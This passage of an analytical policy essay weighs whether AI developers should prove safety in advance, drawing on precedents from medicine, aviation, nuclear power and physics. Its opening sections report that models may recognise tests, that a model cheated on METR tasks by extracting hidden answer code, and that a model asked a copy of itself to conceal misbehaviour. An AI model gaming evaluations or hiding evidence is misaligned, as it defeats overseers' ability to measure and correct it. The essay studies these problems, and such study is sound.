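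The model's success depended most on what it thought the test was measuring. When it correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61 per cent of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, which would be a reason to ignore a warning, it succeeded only 23 per cent of the time. The researchers matched test cases to real ones only approximately, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Still, the study shows that test results may be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), co-written by researchers in the British government, suggests that a model may behave badly in tests because it detects that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

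Developers can check for the problem by comparing how often a model mentions being in a test during safety evaluations and during ordinary use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this comparison for a new model and finds similar rates, except in tests of attempts to get round its safeguards. This suggests that the tests were fairly realistic, but the method misses any case where a model recognises a test without mentioning it. Anthropic concedes in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers think, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company builds more realistic tests from records of its own internal use, and says it will keep several parallel lines of argument for safety. Ord and colleagues recommend using several lines of argument, as long as they are independent.

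### Three answers from one evaluation

Even measuring a model's abilities can go wrong. METR, which evaluates frontier models, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

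The result depended on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. Cheating was part of the problem, but so was the shortage of long tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection are meant to take 16 hours or more. At that length, one or two results can change the estimate substantially.

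Although one test had failed, METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of existing models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgment on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so it had to rely partly on the developer's own data. OpenAI also had the right to approve the post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

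METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also notice something worse. METR might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. In one incident that OpenAI shared, a model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour, which gives some reason for this concern. Under the rule of three, every clean trial counts as evidence of safety, but here a clean record could mean either that the model is safe or that it hides its faults. METR writes that distinguishing the two requires deep access to the company's internal systems, which a traditional evaluation before release doesn't have.

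This is the best support for premise 3 in the evidence on testing, and it supports a narrower claim than the premise makes. METR wants evidence from watching the model at work inside the company, from records of its reasoning and from how the company trained it. A developer can collect all of it before a public release, but much of it doesn't exist until the company has trained the model and begun using it internally.

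### What mathematics rules out

Some writers claim that mathematicians have shown that AI safety cannot be proved. Their best-known argument starts with the halting problem. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever.

No program can determine, for every program, whether it would ever cause harm. If a harmful instruction is added to the end of a harmless program, the combined program causes harm exactly when the original one stops. A perfect safety checker would therefore also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used this argument in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021). Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, generalises it to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

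These results rule out a checker that is right about *every* program. They don't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that only prints "hello" will never do anything else. A regulator could approve the programs whose developers supply a proof and refuse the rest. The theorem implies that the regulator would refuse some safe programs, but others could still pass. Developers could also design their systems to be easier to prove safe.

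Real computers have finite memory, so in principle someone could check every state they might reach, but that could take longer than the age of the universe. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, bases an impossibility argument on this kind of limit. He claims that verifying safety is coNP-complete, which means roughly that a violation is easy to confirm once found, but no known method can quickly confirm in every case that none exists. He also claims that safe systems have "measure zero" among all possible systems, so finding one is like hitting an infinitely thin target.

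Like the halting argument, the first claim is about the hardest cases. Yao says researchers have had promising results verifying specific, limited properties of neural networks. The second claim is less damaging than it sounds, because whole numbers also have measure zero among all numbers, yet people can easily find them on purpose. Yao counts a system as safe only if no input could lead to catastrophe. He argues that his results also hold if developers are allowed a small margin of error, but he ends by offering three choices: limit what AI can do, accept some unverifiable risk, or invent new methods. Someone who requires only that the risk be acceptable can choose the second, so his theorems leave the main dispute open even if they are correct.

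Other researchers are trying to prove as much as they can about AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues including Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, proposes a system with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification in the world the model describes. The approach doesn't require certainty, since the proof may instead set a limit on the probability of harm.

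Sceptics concentrate on the first two parts. Nobody has a mathematical description of how millions of people will react to what an AI system tells them, and nobody has defined harm precisely enough for a proof. Ord and colleagues distinguish between theories, models and calculations. A verifier can nearly eliminate errors of calculation, but it doesn't show that the world model is adequate. The designers of Castle Bravo could have made no arithmetic errors and still got the size of the explosion wrong.

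The approach is therefore much more promising where engineers understand the surroundings well. They might prove that a controller never opens two valves at once, or that the software confining an AI system never passes on a certain kind of message. Such proofs could support part of a safety argument. A proof that a superintelligent system will never harm anyone, which is close to what Bengio says he wants, would need a world model that includes everything the system could affect.

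### Two conclusions from unprovability

Both sides in the dispute over AI sometimes start from the claim that nobody can prove an advanced system safe. Critics of the standard conclude that asking for safety in advance is unreasonable, while Yampolskiy and others conclude that nobody should build the system. Neither conclusion follows from the mathematics without a further premise.

The critics have to add that a condition is unreasonable if nobody can meet it. People don't accept this as a general rule. A city may refuse to license any fireworks factory next to a school, even if no possible design would satisfy its inspectors, because it can do without the factory. An unattainable condition is unreasonable when it makes people give up too much compared with the harm it prevents, which is premise 5 of the critics' case. The critics also have to show that the demand is for proof, and most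 defenders ask for less.

Tamlyn Hunt draws the opposite inference in a Scientific American opinion piece, *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*. Citing Yampolskiy, Hunt argues that any method of controlling a superintelligence will be "only probabilistic, not airtight", and calls for a halt to frontier development while the world debates safety. Jan Leike, then in charge of AI safety at OpenAI, told Hunt that nothing in the real world is perfect and that solutions are either good enough or not.

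Hunt also rejects "good enough" solutions because a superintelligence would exploit any hole, however small, and will probably emerge almost overnight, leaving no time for repairs. Both claims are forecasts. If they are correct, a small flaw is as fatal as a large one, and partial solutions are worthless. But a debate wouldn't make the solutions airtight either, so by this reasoning the halt should never end.

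Yampolskiy doesn't go as far as Hunt. He told Hunt that research might raise the chance of an aligned and controllable AI from 1 per cent to perhaps 2 per cent, and that this may be better than nothing. At those odds, almost anyone would refuse to build the system, whether or not safety could be proved in principle, but few people would mind the lack of a proof if the chance of disaster were one in a billion.

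## How other technologies were judged safe

In premise 2, the critics claim that no technology has ever met a standard of confident safety in advance. Medicines, airliners and nuclear reactors need approval before use, and scientists have delayed a few experiments until they had checked that nothing terrible would happen. These cases show what evidence of safety people have demanded and whether anyone could provide it. Cars, X-rays, leaded petrol, asbestos and CFCs went on sale before anyone required such evidence, so they show what happens without that requirement.

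### Medicines

Tegmark's example in his debate with Ball was thalidomide, a sedative that doctors gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. In the transcript published by The Cognitive Revolution, he says it caused "over 100,000 American babies" to be born without arms or legs. That number is at least hundreds of times too high. American regulators never approved the drug, and the usual count is 17 affected births in the United States, some to mothers who had obtained it abroad, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*. Nobody knows the exact worldwide number, but estimates are usually around 10,000 or a little higher.

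The true history of thalidomide supports Tegmark's argument better than his own version does, because American law already put the burden of proof on the maker. Congress passed that law in 1938, after a company killed about a hundred people by selling an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous solvent. When the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide in September 1960, Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had to decide whether the company had shown the drug to be safe. Thalidomide was already on sale in dozens of countries, and Merrell pressed her constantly, but she kept refusing because the evidence was inadequate (FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*). The agency's historian, John Swann, told The World (2013) that the evidence "looked more like testimonials rather than scientific evidence".

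When Kelsey received the application in 1960, she did not know that thalidomide caused birth defects. Researchers in Germany and Australia made that connection about a year later. *Long-term follow-up of thalidomide embryopathy* notes that routine tests on rodents had found the drug non-toxic. If the FDA had needed evidence of harm to block the drug, Kelsey would have had almost none, and thalidomide would have gone on sale.

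The requirement covered sales but barely covered testing. Merrell sent thalidomide pills to more than 1,200 American doctors for what it called clinical trials, and kept few records of who took them. Kirkus Reviews, reviewing a book by Jennifer Vanderbes, puts the number of patients at about 20,000. Vanderbes, who traced survivors for the book, says in Scientific American's *Wonder Drug Explores Thalidomide’s Secret History and Harms in the U.S* that the drug injured easily a couple of hundred people in the country. Anyone who writes a rule requiring proof of safety before release therefore has to decide how much use counts as a test.

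The near miss helped pass a bill that had been stuck in Congress. The 1962 amendments required makers to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe. They also tightened the rules for trials and ended a system in which applications took effect automatically if the FDA did not object in time.

The standard for approving drugs is reasonable assurance. The FDA weighs a drug's harms against its benefits and accepts that it will sometimes be wrong. A trial of 3,000 patients will usually miss a side effect that affects one in 10,000. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it in 2004, when a longer trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

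### Airliners

Aviation regulators use a much stricter standard, a numerical risk limit. The maker of an airliner must show that any failure that would cause a catastrophe is "extremely improbable". The Federal Aviation Administration's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) describes such a failure as "so remote that it is not anticipated to occur in service" on any large aircraft. Engineers usually take this to mean a probability of no more than one in a billion per hour of flight.

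The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how regulators arrived at the number. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faulty systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators therefore wanted fewer than one accident in ten million flight hours from all of an aircraft's systems together. They assumed that a typical airliner has about 100 possible failures that could kill people, so they divided the target by 100, which gave a limit of one in a billion flight hours for each failure. A world fleet that flew 50 million hours a year could meet the overall target and still have five accidents a year caused by faulty systems.

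As Butler and Finelli showed for software, nobody can test a design for billions of hours. Aircraft makers therefore rely on data about components and on rules about design. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) tells engineers to assume that parts will fail and to combine several protections, because one is seldom enough. If the failure of a single part would be catastrophic, they may not dismiss it as too unlikely to matter, however reliable the part. An inspector can check compliance with this rule by studying the design.

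The Boeing 737 MAX shows how the system can fail. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down based on the reading of a single sensor. This would have broken the rule on single failures if Boeing had classed an unwanted activation as catastrophic, but Boeing put it in a less serious category because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. Faulty sensor readings led to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software, but the FAA let the planes fly while Boeing worked on a fix.

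The strict number gave no protection here because it applied only after someone had made a judgement about pilots, and that judgement was wrong. Ord and colleagues warn about this kind of flaw in safety arguments. Boeing itself made much of the judgement, because the FAA had delegated a large part of the certification work to Boeing employees.

Aviation rules also depend heavily on past accidents. Until 2024, according to the FAA, its rules did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft with a hidden fault that could cause a catastrophe if combined with one other failure. The agency changed this partly because of accidents, and its advisers had begun work on some of the issues in 1992. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that airline passenger deaths worldwide fell from one per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The standard that people now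 cite as a model for AI is both a result of that improvement and one of its causes.

### Nuclear reactors

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, American regulators may license a reactor only if it will provide "adequate protection" to public health and safety. A federal appeals court held in 1987 that adequate protection does not mean zero risk. The applicant has the burden of proof, and the standard is again close to reasonable assurance.

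The law does not set a number, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has adopted its own goals. One is that a reactor should have an accident that damages its core no more than once in 10,000 years of operation. This goal guides the commission's decisions, but missing it does not in itself break the law. With 100 reactors running, the goal allows one such accident a century on average.

Even decades of use have not shown whether American reactors meet the goal. They have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years, and one large commercial reactor has suffered serious core damage, at Three Mile Island in 1979. If the true rate were one in 10,000 reactor-years, there would be about a one in three chance of at least one such accident in that time. Theoretical estimates were also imprecise. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, cite a 1975 government study that put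 the chance of an accident like Three Mile Island between one in 250 and one in 25,000 per reactor-year, without allowing for human error.

Nuclear regulators also had to decide whether to require proof of safety before development or before deployment. In the 1950s a company wanted to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, near Detroit, before engineers had settled all the doubts about its safety. Trade unions sued, arguing that the government had to be sure the reactor was safe before construction began. The Supreme Court ruled in 1961 that a provisional finding of safety was enough for a building permit, as long as a full finding came before operation. Justice William Douglas dissented because he thought officials would find it very hard to refuse a licence once a company had spent millions. The reactor got its operating licence, and in 1966 part of its fuel melted, though nobody was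 hurt.

Critics of precaution often say that regulators stifled American nuclear power. Hansen and Tickner reply that the decline began before Three Mile Island and was largely economic. By September 1974, power companies had delayed 57 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors by a year or more. Fourteen months later they had deferred 122 and cancelled nine. Borrowing had become expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. This weakens the claim that licensing amounted to a ban but does not fully refute it, because changing safety rules were one reason construction cost so much. Companies could still get reactors approved. Regulators licensed two new ones in Georgia in 2012, and these began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, years late and far over budget.

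### Experiments that might have harmed everyone

Drugs, aircraft and reactors can kill many people, but none threatens all of humanity. A few experiments have raised fears of a catastrophe on that scale or close to it, and the scientists involved addressed those fears before going ahead.

In July 1974, before any accident had happened, Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, the technique of transferring genes between species. These included putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria that might infect people. At the Asilomar meeting in February 1975, biologists replaced the pause with rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments and, for some work, weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. In 1976, the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the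 research, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

Researchers then used the contained laboratories to test whether the danger was real. A team at the NIH put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, exposed mice to the bacteria, and found them far less infectious than the virus. The NIH relaxed its rules in stages from the late 1970s, and in 1982 the FDA approved insulin made by engineered bacteria.

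Recombinant DNA is the best counterexample to premise 4, which equates an unmet condition with a permanent ban. Scientists could not have met a demand for evidence of safety in 1974, but within a few years they could. They had asked for reasonable assurance and accepted the burden of proof themselves. This was easier than it would be for superintelligence, because the techniques were controlled by a small community whose members had little commercial reason to break agreed limits. Weakened bacteria were also a good guide to the risk of ordinary ones, and an escape during testing would probably have been limited.

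In 1942, Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could start a fusion reaction that burned the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe's calculations soon convinced his colleagues that it could not. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), dated a year after the first bomb test. They found that burning air would always lose energy through radiation faster than the reactions released it. But they called further work highly desirable because the argument was complicated and lacked a good experimental basis.

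Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. Bethe denied that there had been any such chance. The physicists wanted near-certainty and thought they had it, but they were judging their own project in secret during a war, so no outsider could check their work.

Physicists came closest to facing a public demand for near-certainty when they built new particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened near New York in 2000, some people feared it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical particle that could convert all the matter it touched into strange matter. The laboratory asked four physicists to investigate. They argued that theory made this practically impossible, and that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions on the Moon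 for billions of years without destroying it. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) separately used astronomical evidence to calculate that the chance of disaster was below one in 50 million.

Adrian Kent, in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004), objected that a risk of one in 50 million is not small enough. With six billion people then alive, it allows an average of 120 deaths. He argued that a limit consistent with ordinary radiation policy would be about one in a million billion per year, or even lower if future generations count. Because the four physicists relied mainly on theory, his objection does not refute their conclusion, but it shows how demanding a standard of "acceptable risk" becomes when everyone is exposed.

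The operators of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in Geneva had a stronger case in 2008. Their reviewers calculated that cosmic rays hitting Earth had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes. But particles created by cosmic rays usually fly straight through the planet, while some of those made in a collider might move slowly enough to stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore gave the reviewers a second argument, based on white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop the fast particles too and have survived. Objectors went to court, and in 2010 Germany's constitutional court told one that she had to explain convincingly how the collider might cause damage, and that a general distrust of physics was not enough.

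The collider reviews refute premise 2 even for a very strict demand, since most physicists agreed before the machines started that they would not destroy the world. They could agree on this because similar collisions had already happened many times in nature without causing such a disaster. There is no comparable record of superintelligences running safely.

### Technologies released first

Many other technologies went on sale without anyone having to show they were safe. People who wanted to restrict them had to prove harm, and the makers had at most a duty to take reasonable care.

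| Technology | In use from | Early warning | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1870s | A British factory inspector reported the harm from its dust in 1898 | British dust rules in 1931, and a full ban in 1999 |
| Cars | 1880s | Cars were killing pedestrians by the 1890s | American federal safety standards under a 1966 law |
| X-rays | 1896 | Users reported burns within months | International recommendations on exposure from 1928 |
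| Leaded petrol | 1923 | Workers died of lead poisoning in 1924 | American reductions from the 1970s, and the last sales for cars anywhere in 2021 |
| CFCs | About 1930 | Two chemists predicted damage to the ozone layer in 1974 | American ban on most aerosol uses in 1978, and a global treaty in 1987 |

Cars are the strongest case for learning from use. In the early 1920s, American traffic killed about 24 people for every 100 million miles driven, more than twenty times the rate that Kalra and Paddock used for recent drivers. Better roads, brakes, laws and medicine brought the rate down, and most of these improvements required long experience of real traffic. But many people died while the country was learning, including more than 50,000 in 1966, the year Congress created federal safety standards. Even then, Congress let carmakers certify that their own cars met the standards.

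Critics often cite the law that made a man with a red flag walk in front of each car. AEI's *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024) calls it a classic example of the precautionary principle, and blames regulators for applying fears about runaway horses to a machine that drivers could control better. Parliament wrote the British version for heavy steam engines in 1865, about twenty years before the first petrol car. The law fits AEI's complaint about rules borrowed from an older technology, but it is a poor example of people trying to predict the dangers of a new one. AEI also claims that a regulator who tried to manage true uncertainty would never permit an innovation. Regulators approve new drugs every year without knowing all their effects, so the claim is true only if managing uncertainty means eliminating it.

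After the deaths of 1924, the makers of leaded petrol suspended sales while a government committee investigated. The committee examined about 250 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, over a few months. In 1926 it found no good grounds for a ban, though it warned that longer use might reveal harm and asked for more research. Sales resumed, and Robert Kehoe, a scientist paid by the industry, dominated the research for decades. He insisted that critics prove harm to ordinary people. The pause failed because the committee let sales resume on the strength of a short study that found no harm, and nobody independent was responsible for further research.

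CFCs, which were used in refrigerators and spray cans, are a harder case for defenders of caution. They were not poisonous and did not burn, which made them much safer than the gases they replaced. A regulator in 1930 would almost certainly have approved them after thorough tests, because nobody then had reason to test their effect on the upper atmosphere. Requiring evidence before release helps only against harms that someone has thought of. People have at least named the harm from superintelligence, although they disagree about whether it is real.

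### The cost of delay

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known estimate of the cost of strict drug approval in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Using data from before 1962, he predicted that companies would have introduced about 41 new drugs a year without the 1962 amendments. They actually introduced about 16. He found little sign that the missing drugs were mostly useless, and concluded that patients had lost as much as they would have from a 5 to 10 per cent tax on medicines.

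The main criticism of Peltzman's study is that the 1962 law was not the only thing that changed. New drugs also became rarer in Britain, which had not passed the same law, though research productivity fell further in the United States. Peltzman also judged a drug's value partly by whether doctors kept prescribing it, a doubtful measure when nobody had tested the drug properly. When the US government later reviewed about 3,400 products that had entered the market before 1962, it found nearly a third of them ineffective. Peltzman's result is also often misapplied to safety requirements, which had existed since 1938. The 1962 law added proof of effectiveness, so the result provides little evidence about whether showing safety in advance is too expensive.

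Delay can also kill people. After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, Japan shut down all its reactors and burned more imported fuel, which raised electricity prices by as much as 38 per cent in some regions. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), by Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, compared regions with larger and smaller increases and estimated that higher prices led people to use less heating and caused more deaths in very cold weather. It put the extra deaths at 1,280 or more from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities with 28 per cent of Japan's population. The evacuation around Fukushima caused about 1,230 deaths, and the researchers expected about 130 more from radiation. The shutdown therefore probably killed more people nationwide than the accident.

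This is good evidence for Sunstein's argument that precautions can cause serious harm, but it does not show that the shutdown was a mistake. The accident had already happened, so the shutdown's harm should be compared with that of the future accidents it might have prevented, which the study does not estimate. The regions may also have differed in other ways after the earthquake, such as in how strongly officials urged people to save power. But counting deaths from the extra air pollution, which the estimate leaves out, would make the shutdown look worse.

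Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman used a different method in *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (2014). Scientists had engineered golden rice to contain a source of vitamin A, because a shortage of the vitamin blinds and kills many children in poor countries. No country had approved the crop, although Wesseler and Zilberman treat it as available from the early 2000s. Using an option-value model, they calculated that if India's delay was rational, its government must have thought approval would cost at least $199 million a year. They estimated that Indians had lost about 1.4 million years of life over a decade because of the delay.

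The calculation holds only if farmers could have grown the rice at once. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that opposition was not the main cause of the delay, because breeders were still struggling to produce varieties that yielded as well as ordinary rice. Early versions also contained much less of the vitamin source than later ones. If Stone and Glover are right, regulators were responsible for only part of the loss. The Philippines approved the crop for farmers in 2021, but a court withdrew the approval in 2024 because it was not satisfied that the crop was safe.

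### The cost of acting late

The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001, contains 14 case studies of the opposite mistake, in which governments acted on a hazard too late. The Netherlands, for example, banned asbestos in 1993. Scientists already suspected in 1965 that it caused a rare cancer, but had not proved it. The chapter on asbestos cites a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965 would have prevented about 34,000 deaths and illnesses and saved €19 billion in demolition and compensation.

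These cases show that delay can be disastrous, but not how often early warnings are right, because the editors chose cases in which the warnings were right. Critics said that precaution would produce many false positives. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples and received none that they considered suitable, so for the second volume, in 2013, Hansen and Tickner systematically searched the literature and interviewed experts. They found 88 cases that someone had called an overreaction and checked each against the reviews of international and national scientific bodies. They counted a case as a false positive only if regulators had acted and scientists were later at least 67 per cent confident that the suspected risk did not exist.

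| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm on which regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at too few of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Precaution would have created another risk | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| Real false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

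Saccharin carried a cancer warning in the United States from 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that it does not affect humans in the same way. For about twenty years, American regulators approved no new uses of food irradiation, which kills germs. In 1971 the government encouraged farmers to plant extra maize because it wrongly expected a crop disease to be as destructive as it had been the year before.

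The fourth case, swine flu, was the most harmful. In 1976 one soldier died of a virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but officials feared that distribution would then take too long. About 40 million people received the vaccine. It appeared to cause a rare paralysing illness in one in every 100,000 to 200,000 of them, and the pandemic never came. The precaution was a rapid mass release of a new product, whereas the adviser's proposal would have let officials wait and still vaccinate people later.

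Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false positives is misplaced. Louis Anthony Cox disagreed with an earlier version of their study in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007). He praised the idea of counting false positives but said that the researchers had used questionable criteria to call many highly uncertain risks real. The result is also uncertain because many cases are still disputed. Among the settled risks, 28 were real and four were not, so 12.5 per cent were false alarms. If all 32 disputed risks proved harmless, and regulators had acted on every one, the share would rise to 36 out of 64, or 56 per cent.

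Hansen and Tickner's standard for calling something harmless is also hard to meet. They point out that the international cancer agency had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. Critics of precaution raise the same difficulty about requiring developers to show that a product is safe. Hansen and Tickner's list also cannot include products that companies never developed because approval would have cost too much, which are the losses Peltzman tried to measure. They examined only cases that someone had already complained about, so they cannot say how often regulators restrict something harmless.

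American officials reduced the risk from nitrites without banning them. These preservatives can form cancer-causing chemicals, but they also prevent a deadly kind of food poisoning. In 1978 officials made bacon producers use less nitrite and add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year, nearly all bacon had no measurable amount of the cancer-causing chemicals. Officials could do this because chemists understood the reaction well enough to design a safeguard.

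### Why survivors cannot count extinctions

This history cannot provide the reassuring base rate that Alexander considered on Cowen's behalf. By the rule of three, a hundred inventions without an extinction would still be compatible with a risk of up to 3 per cent from each. Even that limit is unreliable, because only survivors can look back on the record. If each of a hundred inventions carried a 3 per cent chance of extinction, people would survive in only about one world in twenty. Those survivors would see a hundred inventions and no extinction, just as they would if every invention had been perfectly safe.

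Tegmark and Bostrom found this gap in the safety argument for RHIC. People can observe only an Earth that has survived, so its survival alone does not show that the risk is low. They filled the gap with evidence about when planets form, which does not depend on Earth having been lucky. Smaller disasters are also useful evidence, because they leave survivors who can record them. None of the technologies discussed here killed as much as a tenth of humanity, which is some evidence that inventions rarely do harm on that scale. This is evidence about extinction risk only if an invention that could end humanity would probably cause smaller catastrophes first.

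People have almost never demanded certainty that a dangerous technology is safe, and the collider physicists came closest to providing it. But governments have often required makers to show in advance that a risk is acceptable, and makers have often succeeded. Premise 2 is therefore false if the standard is reasonable assurance. Most of these requirements followed disasters, such as the poisonous medicine of 1937 and many air crashes. They also relied on sciences mature enough for inspectors to know what to look for. Developers of superintelligence do not yet have such a science, and Tegmark's side wants the requirement in place before the first disaster. Recombinant DNA is the most encouraging precedent because biologists stopped their experiments before anyone was hurt and developed the missing science in contained laboratories.

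## What AI bills and policy proposals require

In 2024 Hawaii's legislators considered a bill that comes close to the standard critics attack. The drafters wanted the state to "require affirmative proof of safety" from AI developers, and proposed a new office to decide whether and when companies could offer AI tools to consumers. Their version of the precautionary principle, quoted in Reason, requires the state to regulate anything that poses a "substantial possible risk" to people or the environment, even if the evidence of that risk is speculative.

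Sunstein had defined the strong version in nearly the same words to refute it, so his paralysis argument applies directly. An office that followed the definition strictly could neither approve a sepsis model nor refuse it. But in the same passage the drafters call for a balance between innovation and residents' safety, so they probably didn't intend the definition to be read strictly. The bill did not become law, but it would have left the office a great deal of discretion, because the passage sets no threshold for how much proof is enough.

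### How California loosened its standard

State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024 with a strict standard, which he relaxed twice in about six months. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Before training one, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". That required reasonably excluding the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, or come close to having one, even after other people modified it. One such capability was making it much easier to build a biological weapon that could kill many people.

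That is a demanding test for a model that doesn't exist yet, but a developer that failed it could still train the model. The developer then had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and follow a written safety protocol. After training, it had to keep the model from the public only if an unreasonable risk of serious harm remained. A developer that made the determination was exempt from most of the bill's duties.

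The developer had to assess its own model and certify the result to a new state agency under penalty of perjury. Opponents said that engineers could go to prison for honest mistakes. Supporters replied that perjury requires knowingly making a false statement. The magazine Reason wrote that a developer could face criminal penalties if someone else used its model maliciously, but the criminal penalties were for false certification.

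Other critics repeated Howard's objection that nobody can vouch for what strangers will do with a general-purpose model. In the spring Wiener replaced the positive safety determination with an exemption for developers who could give "reasonable assurance" that a model had no hazardous capability. Under the amended text, reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty.

Anthropic asked for larger changes in July, arguing that safety practices were too new for a state to dictate in advance and that the law should instead hold companies responsible for catastrophes caused by their carelessness. In August Wiener changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", which he described as a standard with centuries of common law behind it. He also dropped the perjury provision and the new agency, and let the attorney general seek civil penalties only after actual harm or an imminent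 threat.

The two standards differ most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a laboratory runs every recognised test of whether its model could help someone make a virus, and half the results are ambiguous. The laboratory can't honestly give reasonable assurance, but a court might well find that it took reasonable care. The final bill set a standard for the model as well as for the laboratory's conduct, because it still forbade the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

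The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. His first objection is a reason to regulate more models. He did not claim that developers would be unable to meet the standard, so the veto is poor evidence for premise 3.

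Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million.

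SB 53 does not set a safety standard. No official decides whether a company's framework is good enough, and a company with inconclusive tests may release its model if it makes the required disclosures. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy this law and kept another as its real policy.

### Two arguments for putting the burden on developers

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a much stricter rule in *Taking control* (2023). A company would have to present affirmative evidence that the risk of human extinction was below an acceptable numerical limit before running any experiment that might produce a dangerously powerful system. Miotti and Wasil admit that experts do not yet know how to show that a system meets such a limit, so at first the rule would stop these experiments.

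Miotti and Wasil also propose a worldwide cap on the computing power used to train any one system, and an international institution to research advanced AI under tight security. That institution closely resembles the licensed global monopoly that Ball feared. If researchers can get the missing evidence only by working with powerful systems, somebody has to do that work, and forbidding everyone else to do it creates a monopoly. Miotti and Wasil accept the monopoly because they consider a race between companies more dangerous.

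The other argument comes from international law. A state must take care that activities on its territory do not seriously harm other states, and the harm from an uncontrollable AI system would cross borders. In the *World Charter for Nature* (1982), the United Nations General Assembly added that those who propose a risky activity must show that its benefits outweigh the potential damage. It also said that the activity should not proceed when nobody fully understands the possible harm. If both principles apply to AI, a government that lets a company train a dangerous system without such evidence is failing in its duty to other states.

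The Charter is a weak basis for this conclusion because it is a non-binding resolution about nature, and even in an environmental case the International Court of Justice has declined to reverse the burden of proof. Argentina argued that, under a precautionary approach, Uruguay had to show that a pulp mill on their shared river would do no significant damage. The court ruled in 2010 that precaution might help it interpret the two countries' treaty but did not shift the burden. It also held that a state must assess an industrial project in advance if the project might seriously harm a neighbouring state. The law therefore supports compulsory risk assessments for AI much better than it supports a duty to prove safety.

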